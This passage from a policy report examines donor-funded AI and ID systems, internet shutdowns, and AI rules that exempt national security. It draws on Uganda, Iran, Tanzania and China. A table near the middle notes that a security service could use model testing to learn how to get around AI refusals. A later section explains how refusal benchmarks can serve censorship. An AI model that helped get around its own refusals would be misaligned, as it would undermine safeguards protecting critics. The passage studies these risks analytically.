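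In November 2022 Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found these measures inadequate. Her team examined documents for 20 projects, and only three identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed ways to reduce it. Member states sometimes had just five working days to study a proposal. She doubted that the Commission could use its power to suspend funding for transfers of technology and skills, and a government keeps what it has learned. She suggested that every future proposal include a separate assessment of human rights risks. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, she had by then also opened inquiries into the EU's border agency and its diplomatic service.

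Her finding concerned the Commission's procedures. She did not rule on whether it should have supplied the equipment or examine whether anyone in Niger had used it against activists. A check at the time of delivery isn't enough, because equipment can change hands. In July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, and whatever equipment still worked presumably passed to them.

### Uganda's identity card

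Uganda's national identity card began as a security project. Its original name referred to national security, and the general who took charge of it in 2013 called it "a way to monitor and know where people are". In 2010, the government gave the German company Mühlbauer the first contract, worth about $80 million, without competitive bidding.

*Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Uganda's government spent at least $206 million on the national ID system over ten years. The World Bank contributed at least $10 million to the agency that runs the register, through a maternal and child health project, and gave it technical advice. Britain and Ireland helped fund a cash grant for people over 80, who needed the ID card to collect it. Donors paid directly for only a small part of the system, but they also funded services that Ugandans could not use without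 it.

Based on official figures, between 23% and 33% of Ugandan adults still had no card in 2019 and 2020. Before the card, patients had not needed any single document to see a nurse, but public health centres began demanding it in 2019. Cioffi and colleagues met a pregnant woman who arrived bleeding and could not get treatment because she had no card. A blind 88-year-old man could not collect the grant because his card gave his age as 79. Officials estimated that at least 50,000 people over 80, about a quarter of that age group, had an incorrect card or none.

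People who did have an identity card became easier to trace, since Ugandans need one to get a SIM card. In 2024 Bloomberg and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports published interviews with police officers about how they used the identity register. Two said they could take a person's photo from it, enter it into the Huawei camera system and receive an alert when a camera spotted that person. Another said he had run searches for friends, without a crime to investigate or a court order. The journalists also saw a leaked 50-page police file on Agather Atuhaire, who had reported on parliament's purchase of two luxury cars. Investigators had tracked her movements and phone records without a court order. ACME (2023), a Ugandan media organisation, also found that biometric identity programmes had made it easier to spy on journalists.

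Rosemary Kisembo, who runs the register, denied that police could search it easily, saying that they always needed a court order and that the system recorded every search. But recording searches doesn't prevent them. The Auditor General reported in 2022 that 67 companies and state bodies had irregular access to the data, 41 of them without a signed agreement on how they would use it. The BBC later reported a leak connected to sex traffickers, and the agency opened an investigation with the police, according to Biometric Update.

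Uganda would almost certainly have built the register without the World Bank's money. Donors had a better chance of influencing the rule that turned patients away, because they were paying for maternal health care and the pensioners' grant. They could also have insisted that clinics keep their own patient numbers, which would have reduced the use of a central register.

### When conditions change behaviour

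Research on aid conditions mostly concerns economic reform. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied more than 200 reform programmes backed by World Bank loans. Domestic politics, such as whether the government was elected and how long it had been in power, predicted success fairly well, but the effort the Bank put into preparing and supervising the programmes did not. This suggests that money helps governments that already want to reform but seldom persuades others to do so. Rulers would presumably be even less willing to give up control of the police than to cut a subsidy or a tariff.

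Conditions on aid also work only if donors might withdraw it. Thad Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) found a small positive link between aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa after the Cold War but not during it. He argued that threats to withdraw aid became believable once donors no longer feared losing an ally to the Soviet Union. China's offers of technology may now be weakening such threats again.

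Ethiopia's government had good reason to doubt that its donors would withhold aid over repression. After the disputed 2005 election, security forces killed 200 protesters and arrested more than 30,000 people, and donors suspended direct payments to the national budget. Within months, donors resumed aid through a new programme for district services, and total aid increased. Officials from several countries complained that Britain, the second-largest donor country after the United States, was too favourable to the government and undermined the donors' joint positions. Individual donors also had reason to fear speaking out, since Ethiopia had expelled Norwegian diplomats in 2007.

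Yet donors did change one law. A draft of Ethiopia's 2009 law on charities would have barred foreign-funded local groups from development work, so all aid would have gone through the state. The government removed that part after strong lobbying by donors, but kept the limits on foreign money for human rights work described earlier. Sweden then withdrew from the next phase of the district programme, and the law stayed in place. The government was willing to drop a rule that would have lost it services, but not to tolerate critics.

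The World Bank stopped new loans to Uganda in August 2023 over a law that punishes some homosexual acts with death, and the United States removed the country's trade privileges and restricted its officials' visas. The Bank resumed lending in 2025 with the law still in force. *World Report 2026: Uganda* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) says state surveillance expanded significantly during 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) also reports that the military has unlawfully seized at least five government critics since mid-June 2026. The penalties did not target surveillance, so they don't test whether a condition on surveillance would work.

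Ugandans themselves succeeded more quickly with a smaller demand. In March 2021 the government announced that people would need the identity card to get a covid vaccine. Two local groups sued, and the government soon dropped the rule, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reports. At one rural health centre, staff relaxed the requirement after an angry crowd made them treat a child having convulsions. Groups later sued to make the government accept other documents for health care and the pensioners' grant, according to Biometric Update.

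Aid conditions are therefore most likely to work when they target a specific rule that the government can drop without losing power, when an outsider can check the result, and when donors act together. "Let patients register without the card" meets the first two criteria, but "respect human rights" meets neither. Donors can also require the change before the first payment, so they don't have to threaten to withdraw later.

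### What a security service could do with AI aid

AI capacity-building includes many kinds of help, and each could remove a different obstacle for a security service. In Ethiopia, the service lacked skilled people. A service elsewhere may have the people but lack data, machines or anyone who understands a minority's language. The same aid can therefore be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, depending on what the security service lacks.

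| Help | Use against critics | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Learn which models will help with profiling, and how to get around refusals | Tests for errors and bias in health or legal advice |
| Cyber defence | Inspect internet traffic, or break into critics' phones with the same skills | Backups, updates and training for hospitals, banks and newsrooms |
| Language data | Transcribe and search calls in minority languages | Written questions for testing models; no recordings that identify speakers |
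| Computing power | Run message-reading or face-matching software | Time on machines abroad, through named accounts |
| Public-service tools | Search one register for addresses, relatives and phone numbers | Separate records for each service, and a way to get help without the system |

Cyber defence is the hardest kind of aid to judge, because the country's experts may already work for a spy agency. Human Rights Watch asked Ethiopia to require court approval before its Information Network Security Agency carried out any surveillance. A donor who knew only the agency's name might have thought it a natural partner for protecting hospitals. Training hospital staff directly would also protect patients, though less well if attackers got in through the national phone company.

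Whether language data is safe to publish depends on its form. Segun and colleagues propose tests in more than 25 African languages to show developers where their models fail. A few thousand written questions can test whether a model understands Afan Oromo, but they would do little to train it. Hundreds of hours of recorded phone speech could help build software that lets a farmer who can't read ask a health service a question by phone, but they could also help build software that transcribes intercepted calls. Once a donor publishes the recordings, nobody can stop a security service from downloading them, so the donor has to decide whether to accept that risk before publishing.

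Computing power is easy to divert because nobody can tell what a chip has worked on unless someone keeps records. In the invented example from the previous section, reading every message from 25 million phones took about 46 chips running around the clock. If a donor gave a university 100 such chips and researchers used them for twelve hours a day, the chips could do all that reading in the other twelve, with a little time to spare. Paying for time on computers abroad avoids this, but it gives up the independence that many African governments and researchers want. If a donor does supply machines, it could ask the university to publish how much each group uses them, including at night.

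Public-service tools have the largest benefits and, judging by Uganda, some of the most serious risks. They can also do harm without police involvement. Teo and Bukovska describe a Dutch system for monitoring child benefits that flagged people with two nationalities as a higher risk. They advise donors to ask whether a task needs AI and to compare AI with low-tech methods. A clinic, for example, can track a patient's vaccinations with a number it issued itself. Not recording details the service doesn't need, such as religion or ethnicity, also protects people from later governments. In 1994, killers in Rwanda used identity cards that recorded ethnicity to pick out Tutsi.

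For the invented country's AI safety office, this means no national database and no donated data centre, in addition to the ban on sharing data with the police. Aid could still free government money for other uses, including repression, but funding a small office that the government had not planned to fund frees almost none.

### The American cuts as a test

In 2025 the United States withdrew much of its aid for reasons that had little to do with how the recipients behaved. The Trump administration began dismantling USAID, the main American aid agency, in January. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes, and on 1 July the agency stopped administering aid.

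The cuts affected both governments and groups that defend internet freedom. The United States had long been a major funder of tools for getting around censorship, partly through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that relies on government money. In March 2025 officials cancelled the fund's grant, then withdrew the cancellation after it sued. It is much less clear who has replaced other lost grants. Britain seemed unlikely to do so, because it had announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. If donors keep paying for government AI projects while independent groups lose their funding, aid will build the state's capacity while the people able to report its abuses become weaker.

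The cuts also create an unusual chance to measure how much government money aid frees for repression. Donors usually cut aid because a government has become more repressive, or raise it because the government is reforming, so cause and effect are hard to separate. These cuts came from American politics, and some countries lost far more aid than others, so researchers could compare how spending on clinics and security services changed afterward. If security budgets fell most where American aid had been largest, aid had probably been freeing money for them. If clinics closed while police budgets held steady, withdrawing aid mostly hurts the poor.

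The comparison would need care because many security budgets are secret, countries that relied heavily on American aid also differ in other ways, and more abuses may go unreported where the cuts closed the groups that recorded them. Researchers could partly correct for the missing reports by using evidence that doesn't depend on local groups, such as exiles' testimony and technical measurements of blocked websites.

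Diversion is easier to study directly. Independent interviewers could choose families at random from a district, including those who receive nothing, and speak to them in a place away from home where local officials can't listen. Kisembo says Uganda's register records who looked up whom and when. An outside auditor could take a random sample of police searches and ask for the court order behind each one.

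## Do international rules restrain governments? Internet shutdowns and AI norms

Donors can stop paying and AI companies can close accounts, but international rules usually carry no comparable penalty. Compliance depends on courts, embarrassment and pressure from other governments. Nobody can yet measure how well this works for AI, because the rules are only a few years old and outsiders seldom see how a police force uses a model. Internet shutdowns are a better test because governments have jointly condemned them for about ten years, and engineers abroad can detect a nationwide shutdown within minutes.

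### The rule and the record

In July 2016 the 47 governments elected to the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 32/13 without a vote. They condemned measures that deliberately cut people off from information online in violation of human rights law, and called on all states to stop using them. Such resolutions are not legally binding. The binding rule is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets a government restrict expression only by law and only as far as necessary for aims such as national security or public order. In 2020 the committee that interprets the treaty added that states must not block internet access in connection with peaceful assemblies.

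African bodies have gone further. In 2019 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's human rights charter, declared that states must not "engage in or condone any disruption of access to the internet" for part or all of a population. In June 2020 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled against Togo for cutting the internet in September 2017 during protests against President Faure Gnassingbé. Several groups had sued, and the government pleaded national security, but the judges found that no Togolese law authorised the cut. They ordered the government to pay 2 million CFA francs, a few thousand dollars, and to make sure it did not happen again.

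Togo restricted the internet again five years later. When protests over a new constitution broke out in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, YouTube and other services. From 1 July to 5 September they also slowed the internet every day from nine in the morning until midnight, making it almost useless while people were awake. This account comes from *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now and its coalition against shutdowns.

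The coalition counted at least 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The number of countries affected rose from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Twelve accompanied elections, and governments imposed eleven to stop cheating in exams. Seventy coincided with grave abuses such as murder or torture.

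These totals are a poor measure of whether the rule is weakening. The coalition has grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366, so it notices more shutdowns. If governments had imposed exactly 400 shutdowns every year, and the share the coalition detected had risen from 72% to 78%, its count would have grown from about 289 to about 313 without any change in what governments did. A single entry can also represent very different things.

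| Place, 2025 | What happened | Entries in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, school exams | 36 nationwide cuts and 16 in the Kurdistan region, about two hours at a time | 6 |
| Annobón, an island of Equatorial Guinea | No internet at all since July 2024 | 1 |
| Russia | Reports of hundreds to thousands of cuts, officially against Ukrainian drones | 17 so far |
| Lithuania | A block on two Russian social networks, in line with EU sanctions | 1 |

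The Lithuanian entry is a platform block, which is a good deal narrower than the cuts and slowdowns that this report calls shutdowns.

A rising count also can't show what would have happened without the rule. The records of the four governments that have lost shutdown cases in the ECOWAS court give a slightly better idea. Togo, Nigeria and Guinea are on the 2025 list, although a shutdown in Nigeria isn't necessarily the national government's doing. Senegal is not on the list, but that may be due more to its voters than to the court. The court's 2025 ruling concerned shutdowns ordered under a president whose chosen successor had already lost the 2024 election.

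India's record is somewhat encouraging. In a January 2020 case about Kashmir, its Supreme Court ruled that officials must publish shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Rosson and Anthonio counted 65 shutdowns there in 2025, the fewest since 2017. The number took years to fall, so the ruling is at most part of the explanation, and only Myanmar had more shutdowns that year.

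### Iran, January 2026

Protests over the cost of living began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. At 8 p.m. on 8 January, the government cut the country off from the internet. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, constantly sends signals to devices around the world and records what share respond. In Iran the share fell to about 3%, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). In 2022 the authorities had cut only mobile networks, and only at night, so offices and shops stayed online. This time they also disrupted ordinary phone calls and the National Information Network, the domestic web they had spent more than a decade building.

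During Iran's 2026 shutdown, text messaging returned after about a week, followed by domestic apps and then Google Search. Broad connections to the outside world returned only on 27 January, after nearly twenty days. The authorities still blocked foreign services they had not approved, and Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) puts traffic on 12 February at 58.9% of its earlier level.

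Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the government had acted against "terrorist operations coordinated from abroad", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. In February, Iran's High Council for Human Rights issued a longer defence, *An Elucidating Report on Management of Cyberspace and Communication Restrictions* (2026). It cited Article 4 of the Covenant, which lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It described the measures as necessary, proportionate and temporary, denied that there had been a complete shutdown, and listed precedents from the United States, Britain and France.

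The defence uses the right legal terms but is a poor legal argument. The council wrote that the domestic network stayed available and that official services ran normally, which is hard to reconcile with a week without text messages. It left out the parts of Article 4 that require a government to proclaim the emergency officially and notify the other parties through the UN. It also did not mention that the right to life can never be suspended. One of the American precedents it cited is the suspension of accounts by Twitter, Facebook and YouTube after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but in that case private companies removed some users and the government disconnected nobody.

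The killing in Iran intensified on the day of the internet shutdown. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, told the Human Rights Council that security forces had reportedly used assault rifles and heavy machine guns. On 10 January alone, one hospital in Isfahan appears to have admitted about 500 protesters with pellet wounds to their eyes. Families could not phone to find out who was alive, and some searched through body bags at a Tehran morgue.

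The death toll is still in dispute, partly because of the shutdown. The government's first figure was 3,117, according to The Standard's *Iran internet blackout has lasted two weeks*. By 12 February an American-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths and was examining 11,730 more, and some estimates run to tens of thousands. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said the gap between the figures showed how much the shutdown had hidden. Even so, volunteers inside Iran shared connections through Starlink satellite terminals, and the UN mission studied video that appeared to show security forces firing into crowds.

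In late January the Human Rights Council held a special session and voted by 25 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to condemn the crackdown and order an urgent investigation, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Resolution Extending Mandates of Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). India, Pakistan and Iraq voted against. Of the 313 shutdowns in the 2025 count, 92 occurred in those three countries, though India often opposes resolutions aimed at a single country, so its vote may not have been about the internet. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), governments told Iran that it had acted contrary to the Covenant's articles on expression, assembly and association. Iran's ambassador said his government did not recognise the Council's session or anything it adopted.

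Connections returned a few days after the vote, which may be a coincidence. Filterwatch lists foreign condemnation as one pressure on the government, alongside the unrest itself and the cost to the economy, which the High Council's own report put at up to $37 million a day. On 28 February, when the United States and Israel began air strikes, the authorities cut the country off again, this time for 88 days (Amjadi, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, 2026). In April, during the blackout, the government introduced "Internet Pro", a service that gives approved businesses and officials the access it denies to everyone else. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes this as a move towards a permanent system of ranked access.

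One lasting result of the Geneva vote was that it kept investigators at work. In September 2026 the mission found that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, The National reported. That finding may help a prosecutor one day, but it came too late for the people at the morgue.

### Tanzania, October 2025

Tanzania held an election on 29 October 2025, which the main opposition party, CHADEMA, boycotted. Before the vote, Access Now and its partners asked the government to keep the internet on. Service failed across the country on polling day and stayed off for five days and six hours, according to Internet Society's *Tanzania internet disrupted on election day*. The government also imposed a curfew, and the blackout coincided with a power cut.

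Protesters had filled the streets of Dar es Salaam and other cities. Police used beatings, tear gas and lethal force to disperse them and enforce the lockdown, and shot bystanders as well, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania bystanders shot in post-election crackdown* (2026). People filmed the violence and sent the footage out of the country in small batches. The Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi says the footage became essential evidence once the blackout ended.

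Governments often give no reason for such cuts. Rosson and Anthonio found that officials publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests and political instability in 2025, usually citing national security or public safety when they did. In Tanzania, a commission appointed by President Samia Suluhu Hassan gave the official account of the unrest six months later. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, it portrayed the violence as organised, with roadblocks, arson, coded signals and payments to young men. Organised violence might justify arresting the organisers, but it is a weak reason to disconnect some 70 million people.

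The commission counted 518 dead, including 21 children and 16 members of the security forces, and found that most had died of gunshot wounds. According to Associated Press' *Tanzania postelection inquiry shows 518 people died in last year's violence* (2026), the commission's chairman said the true number was probably higher because some families had buried relatives without taking them to a morgue. Opposition and religious groups say thousands died. The full report had still not been published when Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) came out in May.

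The African Commission voiced concern on 1 November, while the internet was still off, and African Union observers later judged the election undemocratic. According to Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026), this was the first time election observers had publicly condemned a shutdown. Rights groups sued the government in December. None of this visibly shortened the blackout, and the president stayed in office. Less than three months later, neighbouring Uganda cut the internet during its own election, and the African Commission objected again.

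### What a shutdown does

Killings coincided with internet shutdowns in Iran and Tanzania, but two cases can't show whether the pattern is general. *Pulling the Plug* (2015), by the political scientist Anita Gohdes, compares daily killings by Syrian government forces with nationwide internet outages. Because an outage might stop people from recording deaths, Gohdes estimated the number of unrecorded victims from the overlap between several independent lists. If two lists share few names, many victims are probably missing from both. She found that the government killed significantly more people during outages, especially where its troops were fighting armed opponents. The outages seem to have been part of its offensives.

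Her later study, *Repression Technology* (2020), found a more complicated pattern in Syria. She used software to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government into targeted ones, aimed at a particular person, and indiscriminate ones, such as the shelling of a neighbourhood. A larger share of the killings was targeted in provinces with more internet access. Her explanation is that security services can learn whom to look for from a population that is online. The government chose which places to leave connected, so the pattern may partly reflect where it was already in control, though she tried to account for this.

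If Gohdes is right, restoring the internet shifts the danger to different people. AI makes this more important, because a government that can easily read everyone's messages has a reason to keep people talking, preferably on domestic apps. So fewer shutdowns would be good news only if surveillance were not replacing them.

Internet shutdowns did not reliably reduce either violent or peaceful protest in India in 2016, though governments often defend them as a way to stop violence from spreading. Jan Rydzak studied their effects in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), using daily data on protests and shutdowns across India's states and territories. When officials cut the internet, violent protest rose more with each further day than it did where people stayed connected. The effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak reasons that a peaceful march needs organisers who can reach people and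 keep them in order, while a riot needs much less planning.

Officials tend to disconnect places where they already expect trouble, so some of that violence might have happened anyway. India's 2016 protests were also very different from a national uprising. But the study does not support the claim, made by Iran's High Council among others, that a shutdown prevents escalation.

### What AI rules leave out

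The Covenant covers a shutdown ordered by an intelligence service, but the newest AI rules often don't cover what such a service does. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. But none of the Act applies to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them.

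The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a security service lends its system to the police for use against ordinary crime, the Act applies again. In practice, enforcing this limit would require an outsider to learn about the loan, and each member state largely decides for itself what counts as national security.

Hungary tested the Act a month after its prohibitions took effect. In March 2025 parliament changed the law so that police could ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to fine people who attended. Lawyers disagreed about whether the prohibitions applied, because Hungarian police compare still pictures with a database, which may not count as "real-time" identification. In June well over 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police then announced that they would not pursue them. The crowd probably mattered more than the Act, because fining that many people would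 have been laborious and unpopular. But the Act did give the march's defenders a specific argument they wouldn't have had a year earlier.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defence. The security exemption is looser than the EU's because it has no limiting word like "exclusively", but it is granted on the understanding that these activities will still respect international human rights law. So someone wronged by a security service can't rely on the AI treaty, but may still be able to rely on older human rights treaties.

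Existing human rights law can be more useful than rules written for AI. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police apparently used facial recognition to find and arrest him. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, without needing a special AI rule, that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. But Russia had already left the court's system after invading Ukraine and had passed a law to ignore such judgments.

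Critics have the opposite worry about a third treaty, which gives governments new powers. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if no computer was involved. If the invented country in this report set a maximum sentence of five years for "false news", it could use the treaty to ask another member for the account records of an exiled journalist.

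Supporters can point to the convention's safeguards, but these allow a state to refuse a request without requiring it to. The convention has a clause against using it to suppress human rights, which Iran tried to have deleted but lost the vote. A state may also refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. A careful justice ministry in a democracy would probably refuse, but a neighboring government friendly to the requesting state could agree, and the journalist might never find out.

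### When "safety" means the government's safety

Governments also differ about what AI rules should protect. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans discrimination, pornography and incitement to violence, and other provisions protect personal data and children. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment.

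Technical guidance published in 2024 explains how to test for this. A developer builds a bank of questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A second bank contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model therefore can't pass by refusing all political questions, and has to separate acceptable political answers from unacceptable ones.

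A laboratory uses much the same method to make its model refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. It collects bad requests, trains the model to decline them and measures how often it does. Only the list of questions changes if the topic is the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 instead, and a "95% refusal rate" in a shared safety report would look the same in either case.

In December 2025, ASPI and the Human Rights Foundation published the research behind the earlier finding that Beijing ranks the regime's security above human wellbeing. The researchers also found that Chinese language models censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text. ASPI wants democracies to exclude secretly filtered models from public contracts, make developers disclose hidden filters, and protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits and prosecution for testing models. ASPI has a hawkish reputation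 on China, but its remedies don't depend on anyone's view of China. Compulsory disclosure would also expose an American company that secretly filtered its model to please officials in Washington or Delhi.

Not all of China's AI safety work is censorship, and a test for pathogen knowledge is useful whoever writes it. The practical risk is that a joint body adopts a vague category such as "content harmful to social stability". If the invented government joined the testing network and proposed such a category, the other members could ask it to write out the test questions. Very few governments would want to explain to foreign engineers why a question about journalists they have jailed belongs in a safety test.

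### Something to use, or something to hide behind

Defenders of international rules usually argue that the rules are useful to other people, such as judges and campaigners, even when dictators disobey them. The ECOWAS judges had a charter to apply, and Kenyan groups are now challenging four shutdowns in Kenya's High Court. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court have recognised that cutting the internet can contribute to crimes against humanity. In Bangladesh, officials proposed a law in 2025 to ban shutdowns in all circumstances, a year after protesters drove out a prime minister who had shut down the country's internet.

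Critics answer that any government can now use the language of rights to defend its conduct. Iran's council wrote nine pages in terms of necessity and proportionality while most of the country still had only filtered internet access. Iran International's *Guards-linked outlets defend Iran internet shutdown* (2026) reports that Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, called the shutdown "in line with common international practices" without saying which practices. On this view, a new AI declaration mostly gives such officials more phrases to quote.

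The evidence supports a modest version of the case made by the rules' defenders. The rules gave governments little cover, since outsiders could compare the council's claims with IODA's measurements, and 25 governments voted to investigate regardless. The rules did help, but slowly, and they worked best where a court was independent or a government had just changed. I know of no case in this record where a rule by itself stopped a secure ruler from shutting down the internet in a crisis. Promises sometimes hold for a while. The Democratic Republic of the Congo pledged to keep the internet on for its 2023 election, and the count shows no shutdown there that year, but it cut off the city of Goma in January 2025 as rebels closed in.

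AI surveillance will be harder to police than internet shutdowns because outsiders can measure a network outage but not a model sorting messages inside a ministry. Iran's claims about its network would have been much harder to rebut without IODA's outage data. A rule against AI repression is therefore likely to do little unless it comes with a way to detect violations, such as public registers, access for auditors, or reports from the companies whose models officials use.

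A ruler who follows a norm against internet shutdowns gives up a weapon against his opponents when he most wants it. Rules on shared dangers such as laboratory accidents protect him too, so the poor record on shutdowns is weaker evidence about whether governments would follow those rules.

### Measuring whether rules work

The first improvement would be to multiply the length of each outage by the number of people it cut off, instead of counting incidents, and see whether the total has risen since 2016. IODA would be a good source because it has used broadly the same signals in every country for years, so its records don't grow merely because more campaigners are watching. This measure would miss platform blocks and slowdowns, which need separate tests.

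Elections are the best place to look for an effect because their dates are known in advance. For each election since 2016, researchers could estimate the risk of a shutdown from the country's past behaviour, the strength of the opposition and whether protests had begun. They could then check whether governments that had lost a court case, made a public pledge or invited foreign observers cut the internet less often than others facing a similar risk. Governments that make pledges may be the ones that never planned a shutdown, so the most informative cases would be those where a pledge or ruling came from outside, such as a judgment delivered shortly before a vote.

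For AI, we don't know how often officials use the exemptions. Each EU government could report every year how many systems it has exempted on national security grounds, without naming them, and how many of those previously belonged to the police. A sharp rise just after the Act's bans took effect would suggest that agencies were relabelling their tools to avoid them.

Researchers can test what "safety" means without any government's permission. They can ask models from many countries the same several thousand questions, some about weapons and some about subjects each country bans, and publish the refusal rates separately. If a model's refusal rate stays flat on weapons but rises on politics after each new safety rule, the rules are working as censorship.

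## Who decides which governments are a threat?

A donor that refuses to train a police force, a company that closes a ministry's account and an official who blocks a chip shipment have each judged the recipient to be dangerous. They need a test for telling dangerous recipients from harmless ones, and other people have to accept their right to apply it. The invented government could reasonably ask all three why it failed the test and who appointed them to judge.

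### Label, record or use

A country's regime label is the easiest test to apply. Freedom House's analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, and use the totals to class it as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. V-Dem sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its rulers, an electoral autocracy holds unfair ones, and an electoral democracy holds reasonably fair ones. In a liberal democracy, courts and parliament also restrain the government.

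Anyone can look up a country's label, and a company can't quietly change it to suit a good customer. But scores change much more often than classes do. Freedom House's 2025 edition recorded losses of freedom in 60 countries and gains in 34, and only a handful of them changed class. Both organisations also publish early each year about the previous year, so a crackdown that starts in January doesn't affect a country's label until about fourteen months later.

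A label such as "Free" can also miss harm a government does to people outside its electorate. Freedom House rates Israel as Free and rates Gaza separately. Journalists reported that the Israeli military used Lavender, an AI system built by its Unit 8200, to recommend people in Gaza as targets. They also reported that about 10% of its identifications were wrong and that analysts often spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. The military says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria of international law. A supplier that relied on the Free rating would have had no reason to ask what Unit 8200 was doing.

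Judging an agency by its record fails when an agency with a clean record shares what it gets with other agencies. The American company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include local police, shops and homeowners' associations. Few of them are likely to have persecuted anyone, but informal sharing gives federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict the data. A seller could check every customer and still supply an agency it had never checked.

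Judging the use is the most precise of the three tests, but the use can change after the sale. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a modern way to pay fares, which would have passed almost any test of use at the time of purchase. By 2022 the authorities had detained 141 residents identified by Sfera for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported being arrested just before public holidays, when nobody had yet planned a march.

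### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez compare six AI systems, including Lavender, Flock's cameras and Sfera, to find out whether dangerous features vary with regime type. They chose systems that are used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, come from different kinds of regime, and have enough public evidence in English. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, including its public justification, purchase, testing and oversight. Their sources included procurement notices, audits, tribunal testimony and leaked screenshots.

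| System and country | Labels (V-Dem; Freedom House) | Purpose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Liberal democracy; Free | Policing | Officers log vague reasons for searches, so audits catch little |
| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Electoral democracy; Free | Finding suspects | No dedicated law, and wide discretion for operators |
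| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | Liberal democracy; Free | Detecting welfare fraud | More false flags for applicants who were not Dutch |
| Lavender, Israel | Electoral democracy; Free | Choosing military targets | Hurried human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Closed autocracy; Not Free | Policing Xinjiang | Medical, utility and phone data merged to watch Uyghurs |
| Sfera, Russia | Electoral autocracy; Not Free | Metro payments | Police use against protesters |

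The features that enable abuse did not differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, although the researchers had expected them to. Six features recurred in varying combinations: too much reliance on automated decisions, large-scale merging of data, reuse of civil or military systems for new purposes, gaps in law and oversight, staff who ignore the rules, and harm to protected groups. Russia's biometric data law, for example, exempts the security agencies, while Britain relies on a patchwork of recommendations about facial recognition. American officers and Israeli analysts both treated a required check as a formality. In Xinjiang, detentions were based on simple rules, although advanced cameras supplied the data.

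The researchers warn against generalising from six cases that differ so much in scale and purpose. They looked only for features that enable abuse, leaving features that prevent it for later work, and they needed systems with a long public record, which often results from a scandal. The study therefore shows that democracies build systems with dangerous features, but not that they do so as often as autocracies or with equally bad results. Amsterdam's software wrongly flagged some welfare applicants during testing, whereas the Xinjiang platform supported a programme of mass detention.

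Regime type may matter more for whether anyone corrects a mistake. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck for bias, found that it performed worse than the existing process, and scrapped it. Outside evaluators examined only that system and the British vans. Democracy doesn't guarantee correction, since the British and American systems are still spreading. But a regime label may help donors judge how likely they are to hear about an abuse.

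### Anthropic and the Pentagon

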